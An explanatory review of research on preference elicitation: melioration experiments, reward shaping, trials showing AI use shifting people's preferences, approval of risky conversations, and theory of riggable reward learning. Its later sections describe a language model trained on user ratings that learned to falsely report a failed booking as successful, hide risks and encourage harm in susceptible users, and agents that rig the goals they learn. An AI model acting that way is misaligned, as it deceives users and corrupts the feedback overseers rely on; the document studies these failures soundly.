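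A person who repeatedly chooses the tempting option may prefer small rewards now, but she may equally never have had the chance to learn what she would gain by waiting. In the second case, a preference elicitation system would record a mistaken belief as a preference.

### What information changes

If ignorance is the problem, explaining the payoffs should solve it. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this in their fifth experiment, which used the speed version with three groups of 12. The first group got no hint. The second was told that repeated choices might speed up or slow down the payoffs. The third was told which option, chosen repeatedly, sped up both payoffs and which slowed both down. In the last third of the game, the groups chose the tempting option 86%, 73% and 40% of the time, respectively.

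The explicit hint therefore made a large difference, yet only three of the 12 people who received it came close to the best strategy, and two still meliorated. Some who chose poorly could state a sensible rule afterwards. Others said they hadn't fully believed the hint, or had come to doubt it after seeing the results of their choices. The vaguer hint's effect faded, and that group's share of tempting choices rose from 58% in the first two-thirds of the game to 73% at the end. Even the explicit hint left out how large the delayed effect was, so a player could believe it fully and still reasonably think the two seconds saved now were worth more.

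Neth and colleagues had thirty people play the game for two-cent prizes and showed two of the three groups the missing amount. Every ten choices, these groups saw a forecast of what they would win by carrying on as they were and what they would win with the best strategy. One group's forecast covered the next 20 choices, and the other's covered the rest of the game. People made the patient choice 37.8% of the time without forecasts, 46.3% with the short forecast and 55.2% with the long one. The trend is in the expected direction, but with ten people per group the differences were not statistically significant. At least half the people in each group chose the tempting option most of the time. Three people with the long forecast found the best strategy early and kept to it, so forecasts may help some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

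An earlier experiment by the same team gave feedback on past stretches of ten or 100 choices, and nobody adopted the patient strategy. One reason was that ten choices are too few to show its benefit. In the table above, someone who starts walking collects 37 points in the first ten evenings, compared with 40 for staying on the sofa. If an app accurately reported her progress every ten evenings, its first report would show that she had done worse by walking.

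Knowing her current state can also help a person choose. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, found that visual cues matching the hidden state of the task helped people resist short-term rewards. Participants chose between two robots that produced oxygen on Mars, and a row of lights on the screen reflected how often they had recently chosen the patient robot. For the walking user, the equivalent would be a display of how many of the last ten evenings she had walked. She could then see that a poor evening at two out of ten and a good one at nine out of ten came from different situations rather than chance.

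The cue has to distinguish the states clearly. Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, repeated the robot task with 180 students and varied the lights. Ten lights, one for each state, led to more patient choices than two or five lights, each of which stood for several states. But the advantage of ten lights over no lights was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the 1993 money machine, an arrow showing the recent share of choices made no significant difference either. In Gureckis and Love (2009), *Learning in noise*, unreliable state cues harmed learning more than equally unreliable rewards did. An app that often missed walks because its user left her wristband at home might therefore do better to show no tally.

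Some accurate information makes choices worse. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, showed people what they would have received from the option they had just turned down, which severely hindered their long-run choices. In the walking example, the app could truthfully report after every walk that the sofa would have given her 3 more points that evening. These reports would push her toward the routine that yields 4.

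A system can also help by asking people to consider many choices together. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish narrow bracketing, deciding each case in isolation, from broad bracketing, weighing the combined consequences of many cases. The question "Will you walk tonight?" invites someone to compare 1 point for walking with 4 for not walking. "How many of the next 30 evenings do you want to walk?" could invite her to compare the totals starting from x = 0, which are 177 points for always walking and 120 for never walking.

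But it will do so only if she knows how the evenings affect one another. If she doesn't, she may multiply tonight's payoffs by 30, get 30 points for walking and 120 for the sofa, and feel surer than before that she should stay in. A broad question therefore works best alongside the facts about delayed effects. The bracket also has to be wide enough, since the sofa would still come out ahead over ten evenings. Even then, the system has two conflicting answers, one about tonight and one about the month. Deciding which one to serve, and over what horizon, is a separate problem.

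### Bringing the later value forward

A system can make the delayed effect part of the immediate payoff instead of explaining it. Cheng, Gao and colleagues suggest in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* that people may overcome a poor choice if cues give the better option a clear immediate outcome.

In the walking example, the app could add 6 points for a walk and subtract 6x points every evening, whatever she does. The options then pay

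walk = 1 + 6x + 6 − 6x = 7

sofa = 4 + 6x − 6x = 4

The choice that looks better tonight is now also better in the long run, and the numbers exactly match what the two routines yield. A user who starts from no walks and then walks every evening receives 6 bonus points on the first evening, 5.4 on the second and so on down to 0.6 on the tenth, 33 in all. After that, the bonus for walking and the nightly deduction cancel out while she keeps walking. If she then returns to the sofa for ten evenings, she loses the same 33 points, so she cannot gain by going back and forth.

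Reinforcement learning researchers call this technique potential-based reward shaping. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied it to people in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement*. They used artificial intelligence to calculate the long-run value of each step in a task and converted it into points, so that the step that immediately earned the most points was also the best in the long run. In four increasingly realistic experiments, this helped people make better decisions faster and procrastinate less.

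Such points can inform the user or change her payoffs, and often they do both. If they are only numbers on a screen, they don't make the walk more pleasant, and the score serves as brief advice about the walk's long-run value. If she can exchange them for money or enjoys collecting them, they are an additional reward.

Information and incentives have different effects on a user who has a good reason to stay in. Suppose she knows about the delayed benefits of going out but has a sore knee, which the app's payoffs leave out. An explanation will not change her mind because it tells her nothing new, but a large enough reward will still get her to go out. Information therefore leaves more room for preferences that the system has failed to measure, whereas an incentive can override them, which raises the question of when that is justified. However, incentives can still work for people who understand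 the long-run effects but stay in because the sofa is tempting.

They also affect what the system can learn. If the user walks while the bonus is on offer, her choice shows that she prefers the walk plus the bonus to the sofa. A system that counts this as evidence that she likes walking will overestimate how often she would walk without the bonus. If the bonus stops, a meliorator goes back to the sofa, which is still worth 3 points more on any given evening.

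Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) model the assistant's side of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*. "Frictionful" tasks, such as taking up exercise, require effort for a long time before they bring much reward. The paper models the person as a planner whose plans can go wrong because of features of her decision problem, such as a very low discount factor (the number by which she multiplies a reward's value for each step she must wait). The assistant intervenes to change those features, and learns which intervention to use and when. The model of the person is deliberately simple so that the assistant can adapt before she gives up on it. In theory and in simulations, policies planned with these simple models also worked for more complicated models of human behaviour. These results are encouraging but are not yet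 evidence about real users.

Applying the model to the walking example shows why the choice of intervention matters. A user who knows the payoffs will walk if her discount factor is above about 0.87 per evening. One user has a factor of 0.8 and fully understands the delayed effect. She values the later benefits of a walk at 2.1 points, less than the 3 points she gives up by walking. Another user has a factor of 0.95 but believes the delayed effect is half its true size, so she values the later benefits at 2.3 points. Both therefore stay on the sofa every evening.

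If the app explains the true effect, the second user revises her estimate to 4.6 points and starts walking, while the first still doesn't walk. Their responses show that the second user was misinformed, which their earlier choices did not. If the app instead reduces the unpleasantness of walking by one point, to 2 points, perhaps by finding them company, both users walk. More people walk in this case, but the system still doesn't learn which user was misinformed.

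## Preference shifts measured in people who use AI systems

People learn what an AI assistant is good for by using it, and that experience affects where they next turn for help. This makes the choice path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices or experiences influence later ones. Because an AI system is nearly always available and a friend often isn't, people may gain experience with the AI even if they wouldn't have picked it. Researchers have measured effects of earlier use on later choices in randomized trials with chatbots, some lasting weeks, and in logs of ordinary use.

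### One conversation and the next choice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments on whom people turn to for emotional support. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of preference. Participants chatted by text for five minutes, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI, and afterwards said whom they would choose next time. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners and the chatbot received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

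Of the 529 people who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who talked to a person. The effect appeared both among people who had first asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human. Because partners were assigned at random, existing preferences can't explain the difference, though they could in the free-choice design.

Most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who talked to a human listener and became less keen on the AI. Before the conversation, 67.7% of those who went on to talk to the AI had asked for an AI as their first choice, and that share rose by only about 2 points afterward. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, or nearly 17 points. This comparison is rough, since the later question concerned a future experience and offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant.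 A group that had no conversation would have provided a proper baseline.

The participants' ratings suggest that they were learning how good each kind of listener was. After talking to a person, they rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected, while their rating of the emotional support hardly changed. After talking to the AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Someone may switch partners on discovering that one is kinder than she thought, even though she still wants a kind listener as much as before. The experiments don't rule out a true preference shift, but asking people again afterwards how much each quality mattered to them would be a better test of it.

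Satisfaction with the AI also depended on whether people had chosen it. People who had chosen the AI and got it were 1.2 to 1.3 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to a human. They also reported more empathy and enjoyment. Those who had wanted a human and got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than people with a human partner, but did not rate the conversation significantly better in any other respect. When Shi and colleagues had a language model score the chatbot's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between messages sent to people who had asked for an AI and messages sent to people who hadn't. The same quality of support apparently felt better to people who had wanted it from an AI. A company that collects ratings only from people who chose its assistant will therefore overestimate how much everyone else would like it.

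The human listeners were strangers taking part in the same paid study, and they wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. In daily life, the alternative to an AI is more often a friend, a partner or a therapist, and the results might differ if people could choose one of them.

A rough calculation gives a sense of how long one such experience could matter. Suppose that 70.1% of people choose an AI after a conversation with an AI and 45.5% after one with a human, that only the latest conversation counts, and that from then on everyone gets the partner they choose. If p is the share choosing an AI on one occasion, the share on the next is

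0.701p + 0.455(1 − p) = 0.455 + 0.246p.

People who start with an AI choose an AI 70.1% of the time on the second occasion, 62.7% on the third and 60.9% on the fourth. For people who start with a human, the figures are 45.5%, 56.7% and 59.4%. Both groups approach about 60%, and by the fourth occasion the first experience makes little difference.

If half of those who want to talk to a human can't find one and talk to an AI instead, the share who prefer an AI settles at about 66%, and about 83% of all conversations are with an AI. The shift could also be larger if the effects of repeated conversations add up, which a five-minute experiment can't measure.

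### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial in collaboration with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the trial, participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could mark more than one option, so the percentages for AI and humans add up to more than 100.

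Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes differed by topic.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Change in points | Chose a human, before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
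| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

The overall change is weak evidence of influence because it only compares the same people at two times. News about AI during the month might have changed their answers, and so might seeing the same questionnaire twice. The size of the change also depends on how many people the researchers assigned to each topic. The randomized comparison avoids these problems. All three groups lived through the same month, used the same product and answered the same surveys, so outside events should have affected them about equally. Compared with the non-personal group, the preference for AI rose 12.8 points more in the personal group and 10.7 points more in the open-ended group. Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment for people's initial answers. Only the personal group's preference for a human fell significantly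 more than the non-personal group's.

The comparison is weakened by a difference that existed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group would already choose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. Dropouts may explain it, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group, and those who stayed may have been easier to persuade. Adjusting for initial answers helps, but it can't remove a difference in how easily people change their minds.

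The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it measures the influence of personal conversations against a reference policy of non-personal ones, not the influence of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

Within the trial, participants were more likely to choose an AI at the end if ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings. This is only a correlation, since people who already lean toward AI may confide more and so receive more validation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effect of affirmation directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with no AI or with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed impartial or challenged them. Compared with the impartial chatbot, the affirming one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends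 and family and from the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The shift therefore isn't limited to comparisons between AI and strangers. The affirming group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. In a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, the relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 compared with the colder versions. In a separate trial, people who had only one conversation showed no such difference a month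 later. The outcome differs from the one in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but these results fit the idea that the effect of a single experience fades while repeated experiences have a lasting effect.

Learning about quality explains Kirk and colleagues' results less completely. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. If users had only discovered that the AI was better than they thought, their enjoyment should have risen along with their attachment. The pattern looks more like a change in what people want. However, the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may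 partly have been a reaction to the end of the study.

All these trials relied largely on what people said they would do or how they felt. None followed people afterwards to see whom they turned to when something went wrong. The month-long trials used older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller with current assistants.

### Approval of riskier conversations

Developers still train assistants partly on users' ratings of responses, so it matters what those ratings measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

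A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three risks. The potential for false beliefs would count as severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential for borrowed values if the user systematically handed moral judgments to the AI, and the potential for misaligned actions if the user outsourced many personal decisions to it. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

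Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, the rates were about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Risk was concentrated in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

These figures measure risk, not preference shifts. A transcript seldom shows what a user valued before the conversation or did after it. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. They found no visible change of this kind in users' value judgments, but someone who has taken on an assistant's values may not notice, let alone tell the assistant.

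To study approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when the text contained signs that a user had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

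The drop in approval is less informative than it looks, because the classifier often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who write that they regret following advice tend to give it a thumbs down. The high approval among users with false beliefs is more informative, because they judged the conversation using beliefs it had helped to give them.

Approval is therefore a poor signal of long-term benefit, even when users rate honestly. They usually rate a conversation before they have lived with its results. Someone who sends a message the assistant wrote and loses a friend over it may never return to change the rating. The conversation may also have shaped the preferences by which the user judges it, as in the walking example.

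Sharma and colleagues' data don't show that users approved of these conversations because they were risky. People choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Emotional conversations might make people more likely to leave a rating. The team did find the same pattern across subject areas, so topic is a less likely explanation. Some users may also want to defer to an assistant.

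Controlled comparisons support the concern. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try the affirming, impartial and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, the affirming style had lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives. Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking AI had strong initial appeal, but that using it for a month brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

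Ratings are still useful for some purposes. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people judged the relationship-seeking and colder versions about equally helpful, and that comparison stayed stable over the month. Ratings of helpfulness may therefore be more reliable than ratings of how engaging a conversation was. Users' clicks also do not pass unchanged into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that predicts which responses people would prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the responses it scored highest changed the share of such answers little, so the model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for riskier conversations, but it did not do much to reduce them either.

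### Requests that users stop making

An assistant can also distort its own data by failing. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied users of a smartphone voice assistant. All of the team worked at Apple except one, a former intern there. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users, had reviewers judge whether the reply was helpful, and tracked when each user next spoke to the assistant.

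An unhelpful reply made people less likely to return. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours later and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The team could not assign unhelpful replies at random, so they adjusted for the device, the type of request, the time of day and how active the user had been. Unmeasured factors, such as a noisy room or a passing need, could still have contributed.

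Requests from a separate sample of 5,000 users over six months were scored for perplexity, a measure of how hard the wording is for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scored 20.4. In the first month, new users' requests had an average perplexity 30% higher than existing users', but the gap gradually closed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to answer a high-perplexity request unhelpfully.

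The gap could have closed because some people learned to stick to simple requests that worked and because others gave up. Requests from new users who soon dropped out had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. Xiu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but don't estimate how much each contributed. They counted anyone with no activity in the first 60 days of the study as a new user, so the group also included some people who were returning after a break.

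Both processes can occur without any change in what people want. Someone who stops asking about snowfall may be just as curious about it and have learned only that the assistant can't help. But the log now contains fewer questions about snow and a higher success rate. A system that treats requests as preferences would infer that its users mainly want what it already does well, and a developer who relied on the log would have little reason to improve the answers about snow.

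Satisfaction surveys have a similar problem. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied, and dissatisfaction makes a person 30 percentage points less likely to be active at the time of the survey. Twelve of the 40 dissatisfied users are missing, so 60 of the remaining 88, or 68%, report being satisfied. Xiu and colleagues give this example, but 30 points is far more than the effect they measured for a single unhelpful reply. With a difference of 3.2 points, the survey result would be 60.8%, less than one point too high. The bias would be large only if repeated failures made people much more likely to leave than one failure does. Surveying everyone who has used the assistant, including those who have stopped, would reduce this bias. To recover the missing requests, Xiu and colleagues recommend giving more weight to what new users ask while they are still exploring, before they learn what not to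 ask.

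## How a learning system can steer the answers it receives

The voice assistant's log became misleading by accident, but some systems can be rewarded for distorting what they learn. Engineers usually have software learn a goal in one stage and pursue it in another. An assistant that serves someone for months does both at once, so its score depends on answers the person hasn't given yet, and its actions can affect those answers. It may then score better by changing what the person says than by doing what the person wants.

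*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when a learning system can steer the answers it receives. The agent in the paper knows how likely each outcome is and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, as measured by the reward function it will have learned by the end. If the agent can affect which reward function it learns, it will favour one that is easy to satisfy.

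### Asking a parent about a career

In the paper's main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, gets a definite answer and adopts it as the goal. It is easier to do well at banking, so the child will score 10 if the parent answers "banker" and 1 if the parent answers "doctor". These scores measure how well the child does at the adopted goal, not which career is better for the child.

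Suppose the parents always agree, and the two possible answers are equally likely. Then it makes no difference which parent the child asks, because the answer is already settled. This learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning it only uncovers facts fixed independently of the learner's actions.

Now suppose the parents decide independently, and each is equally likely to say either career. The child still has no reason to favour asking one parent, since the expected score is 5.5 either way. But half the time the parents would give different answers, and then the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career. This makes the process influenceable, even though it is unriggable because the child can't shift the expected conclusion.

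Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Choosing which parent to ask now means choosing the career, and a child who wants a high score asks the mother. The process is riggable, meaning that the learner can shift the expected conclusion through its choice of actions. Asking hardly counts as learning, since the child already knew both answers.

Most families would fall between these cases. If the mother says "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q, asking the mother is worth 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p points and asking the father is worth 1 + 9q. The process is unriggable only if p and q are equal, and uninfluenceable only if the parents never disagree. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the child would give up to 0.9 points to ask the mother, even if she knows no more about careers than the father.

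A walking app can similarly steer its user's answer by choosing when to ask whether she wants more suggestions. If she tends to say yes after a sunny walk and no on a wet evening, the app will get more yeses by asking after sunny walks.

### The definitions

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. An environment μ specifies how the world responds to each action, and the prior ξ gives the agent's initial probabilities for the possible environments. A learning process ρ assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) given h.

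The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, linking environments directly to reward functions, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The world determines the right goal, or the probability that each goal is right, regardless of what the agent does. The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

The independent parents fail this test. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is the goal while this world is still possible, so the rule must link this world to banking. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes equally certain of medicine, so the rule must also link this world to medicine, and no rule can link one world to both goals.

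For the weaker property, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might hold after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h<sub>m</sub>, the expected result

Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | h<sub>m</sub>, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Whatever the agent plans to do, it expects to reach the same conclusion on average. Every uninfluenceable process has this property.

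An unriggable estimate therefore has no predictable drift. Whatever the agent does next, its current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might hold afterward. The app in the four-week example fails this test if it uses the user's latest acceptance rate to measure what she wants. A month of suggestions would raise its estimate to 60%, while a month of silence would leave it at 40%. The definition of riggability covers useful information and true preference shifts as well as pressure, so a riggable process isn't necessarily harmful.

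### Reversing the goal before a coin flip

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. An agent will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with the goal that its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals for heads and tails but not the sides. If it does, heads will mean that it plays white and tries to make black win.

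Each goal has an overall probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap, which reverses the intended link between the coin and the goal.

Averages could hide the same fault in preference elicitation. Suppose half of an app's users want more suggestions and half want fewer. If the app recorded every answer backwards, every user would get the opposite of what they asked for, but the totals would stay the same, so an auditor who checked only the totals would miss the error.

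Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing the facts it learns from, but designers still have to link those facts to sensible goals. Processes with the same expected reward functions have the same best policy, so swapping the goals is still the best move under the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process. Constructing such a counterpart can also require strange goals. For the independent parents, the paper links the world in which both say "banker" to one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward, which penalizes success as a doctor.

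### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. In the family where the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the father is better by either standard if asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point whatever the goal. Judged by banking, the child scores 10 after asking the father and 9 after asking the mother. Judged by medicine, the scores are 1 and 0.

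The child asks the mother anyway, because asking her leads to the banking goal and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the medical goal and a score of 1. The child accepts a guaranteed loss under every candidate goal to end up with the easier one.

An agent with an unriggable process never does this. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy accept such a loss. A relabelling changes what each goal rewards but not how evidence selects a goal. A riggable learner may still avoid such losses under its actual rewards, as the child does when asking the mother carries no penalty.

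Watching the agent may not reveal the weakness, because an agent with an ordinary fixed reward function could behave exactly the same way. To find it, an auditor would need to know how the agent's goal depends on what people tell it.

### The sealed envelope

The paper's remedy is to have the agent learn what people would have said if it had not influenced them. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward function that was in a sealed envelope an hour ago. That process is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change the past. If the agent is told to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put it in. A third option is to tell the agent to maximize the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put in its own reward function, but doing so gives it no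 information about what the envelope would have contained.

To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy π<sub>0</sub> and define the correct goal in each environment as

P(R | η, μ) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π<sub>0</sub>, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The agent treats the conclusion the original process would have reached under the default policy as the fact it needs to discover.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, were next to the agent's starting square. The father was one square away and the mother two, and each move subtracted 0.1 points. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and weighted the two careers equally if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defined the correct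 goal. The table gives the expected scores of each agent's best policy.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by the goal it adopts | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

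In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother and back to collect an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer would change its goal. In the second, more worrying case, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them, kept its half-weight on banking and took the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own standard but −0.1 by the correct one. An app with this fault would not ask users whether they want fewer reminders if it could predict that they would say yes. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer, and collected the wrong object whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

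The counterfactual agent did better partly because of how the experiment defined success. The mother's answer counted as correct only because the default policy led to her. If the designers had chosen a default that led to the father, medicine would have been the correct career in the first case. The method prevents the agent from choosing the answer, but the designers can still determine it through their choice of default.

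### Language models trained on ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to steer the people who rate them. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It had learned to exploit temporal feedback, since its messages changed what users did and their experience then changed later ratings.

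In conversations resembling therapy, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so while giving the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss a problem this rare. Training the model on safety data at the same time, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

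These experiments show that training can produce such strategies when ratings reward them, but not how often real ratings reward them. Williams and colleagues wrote backgrounds for the susceptible users that suggested they were gullible or overdependent, which gave the model a cue for identifying them. They also acknowledge that the setting with harmful choices was unrealistic, because the simulated users had good experiences after making those choices.

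The experiment also fits the theory only loosely, since the model always pursued good ratings and never had to learn which of several goals was right. But the results suggest that collecting ratings and retraining the model in separate stages gives little protection if the stages keep alternating. The team separated them this way, and the model still learned to influence its raters.

### What a person would have said

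Under the counterfactual remedy, the walking app would serve the preferences the user would have reported if it had never prompted her. This works only if there is a fact about what she would have said and the app can estimate it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even a change of wording can alter an answer. What a person would have said is therefore defined only once someone specifies the question. Each reasonable way of asking may produce a different answer, just as a child may answer each parent differently. Someone has to choose among these answers, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use.

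Estimation is also harder than in the grid, where the counterfactual agent could find the right answer by walking to the mother. Nobody can interview the version of the user who never installed the app. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent can learn the counterfactual answer if the causes of people's answers are learnable and work the same way with and without its influence. A randomized group of people who get no prompts would help, but it would give an average for similar people rather than this user's own answer. The app could also easily save the answers she gave before its first prompt, but they would go out of date.

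Serving a person's counterfactual preferences could be wrong even if the system estimates them perfectly. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real change in preference if the person would not have made it under the default policy. If the user has come to like walking because of the app, the learner keeps serving the 40% baseline, no matter how clearly she says she has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues add that serving the preferences a person would have had without the system can still reward influence.

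In the alternative that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the system treats the user's answers as evidence about a fixed preference that it never observes. Under certain assumptions, the system's only possible reason to influence those answers is to make them more informative. One assumption is that rewards depend on what the user wants, not on her answers.

But direct learning needs a model of how preferences produce answers, and designers must supply it because the true preference never appears in the data. They commonly assume that people usually pick what they prefer, with some random error. Under that model, the system would treat acceptances caused by the app's own prompts as ordinary evidence of the user's taste. Its estimate would then be wrong, even though the system was not trying to distort it.

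Uninfluenceable learning also does not protect people from a system that seeks information too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. A milder example would be an app that asked questions all day, which could wear out the user without shifting the app's expected conclusion.

### Goals that people can still revise

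Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs. This is because people's corrections depend on what they have seen the system do, so the system's behaviour affects which corrections it gets. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

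That is a serious limitation for preference elicitation, where people often need to revise what they have said, as most participants in the care-planning study did. A system that couldn't accept these revisions would be harder to manipulate but a poor assistant. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable and easier to modify.

Later work partly relaxes the conditions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who share a reward, but only the person knows the current preference, which can change in every round. They prove that, in the long run, suitable algorithms achieve an average reward of at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely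 held conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. This condition excludes temporal feedback, because the user's tastes may change with the seasons but not in response to the app. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Those limits apply to the worst case, in which an adversary picks each new preference, so better guarantees may be possible for people whose preferences change in more regular ways.

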